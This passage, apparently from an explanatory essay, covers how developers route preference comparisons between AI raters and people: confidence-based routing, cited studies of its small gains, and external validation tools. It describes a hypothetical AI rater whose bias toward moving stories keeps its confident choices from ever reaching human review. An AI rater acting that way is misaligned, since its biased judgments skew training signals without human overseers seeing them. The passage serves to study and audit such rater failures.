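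No such referee exists, so a developer has to decide in advance which comparisons to send to people. The usual method is to send those about which the model is least confident. This worked for Jain and colleagues on facts, but it raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points for Xu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and raters. Even when they chose the best method for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of using only the more accurate of the two sources. The method would also fail if an AI rater strongly preferred moving stories, because the rater would be confident when it chose one and the comparison would never reach a person.

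Tools can give an AI rater information that doesn't depend on how an answer sounds. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that tools for checking answers against outside evidence often made AI raters more accurate. Accuracy improved most on advanced programming, where a rater can run the code. It also improved on long factual answers, but results on advanced mathematics were mixed. The paper warns that such tools add cost and complexity and will not suit every task.

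In the two-weight model, a tool raises a but may leave c unchanged. As with human raters, a search could show that a "studies prove" claim is unfounded but could not settle whether the widow's account is true, so the AI rater's judgment of her story would depend on how it treats a claim with no evidence for or against it. A developer can test this by running the matched-pair audit on the AI rater too.
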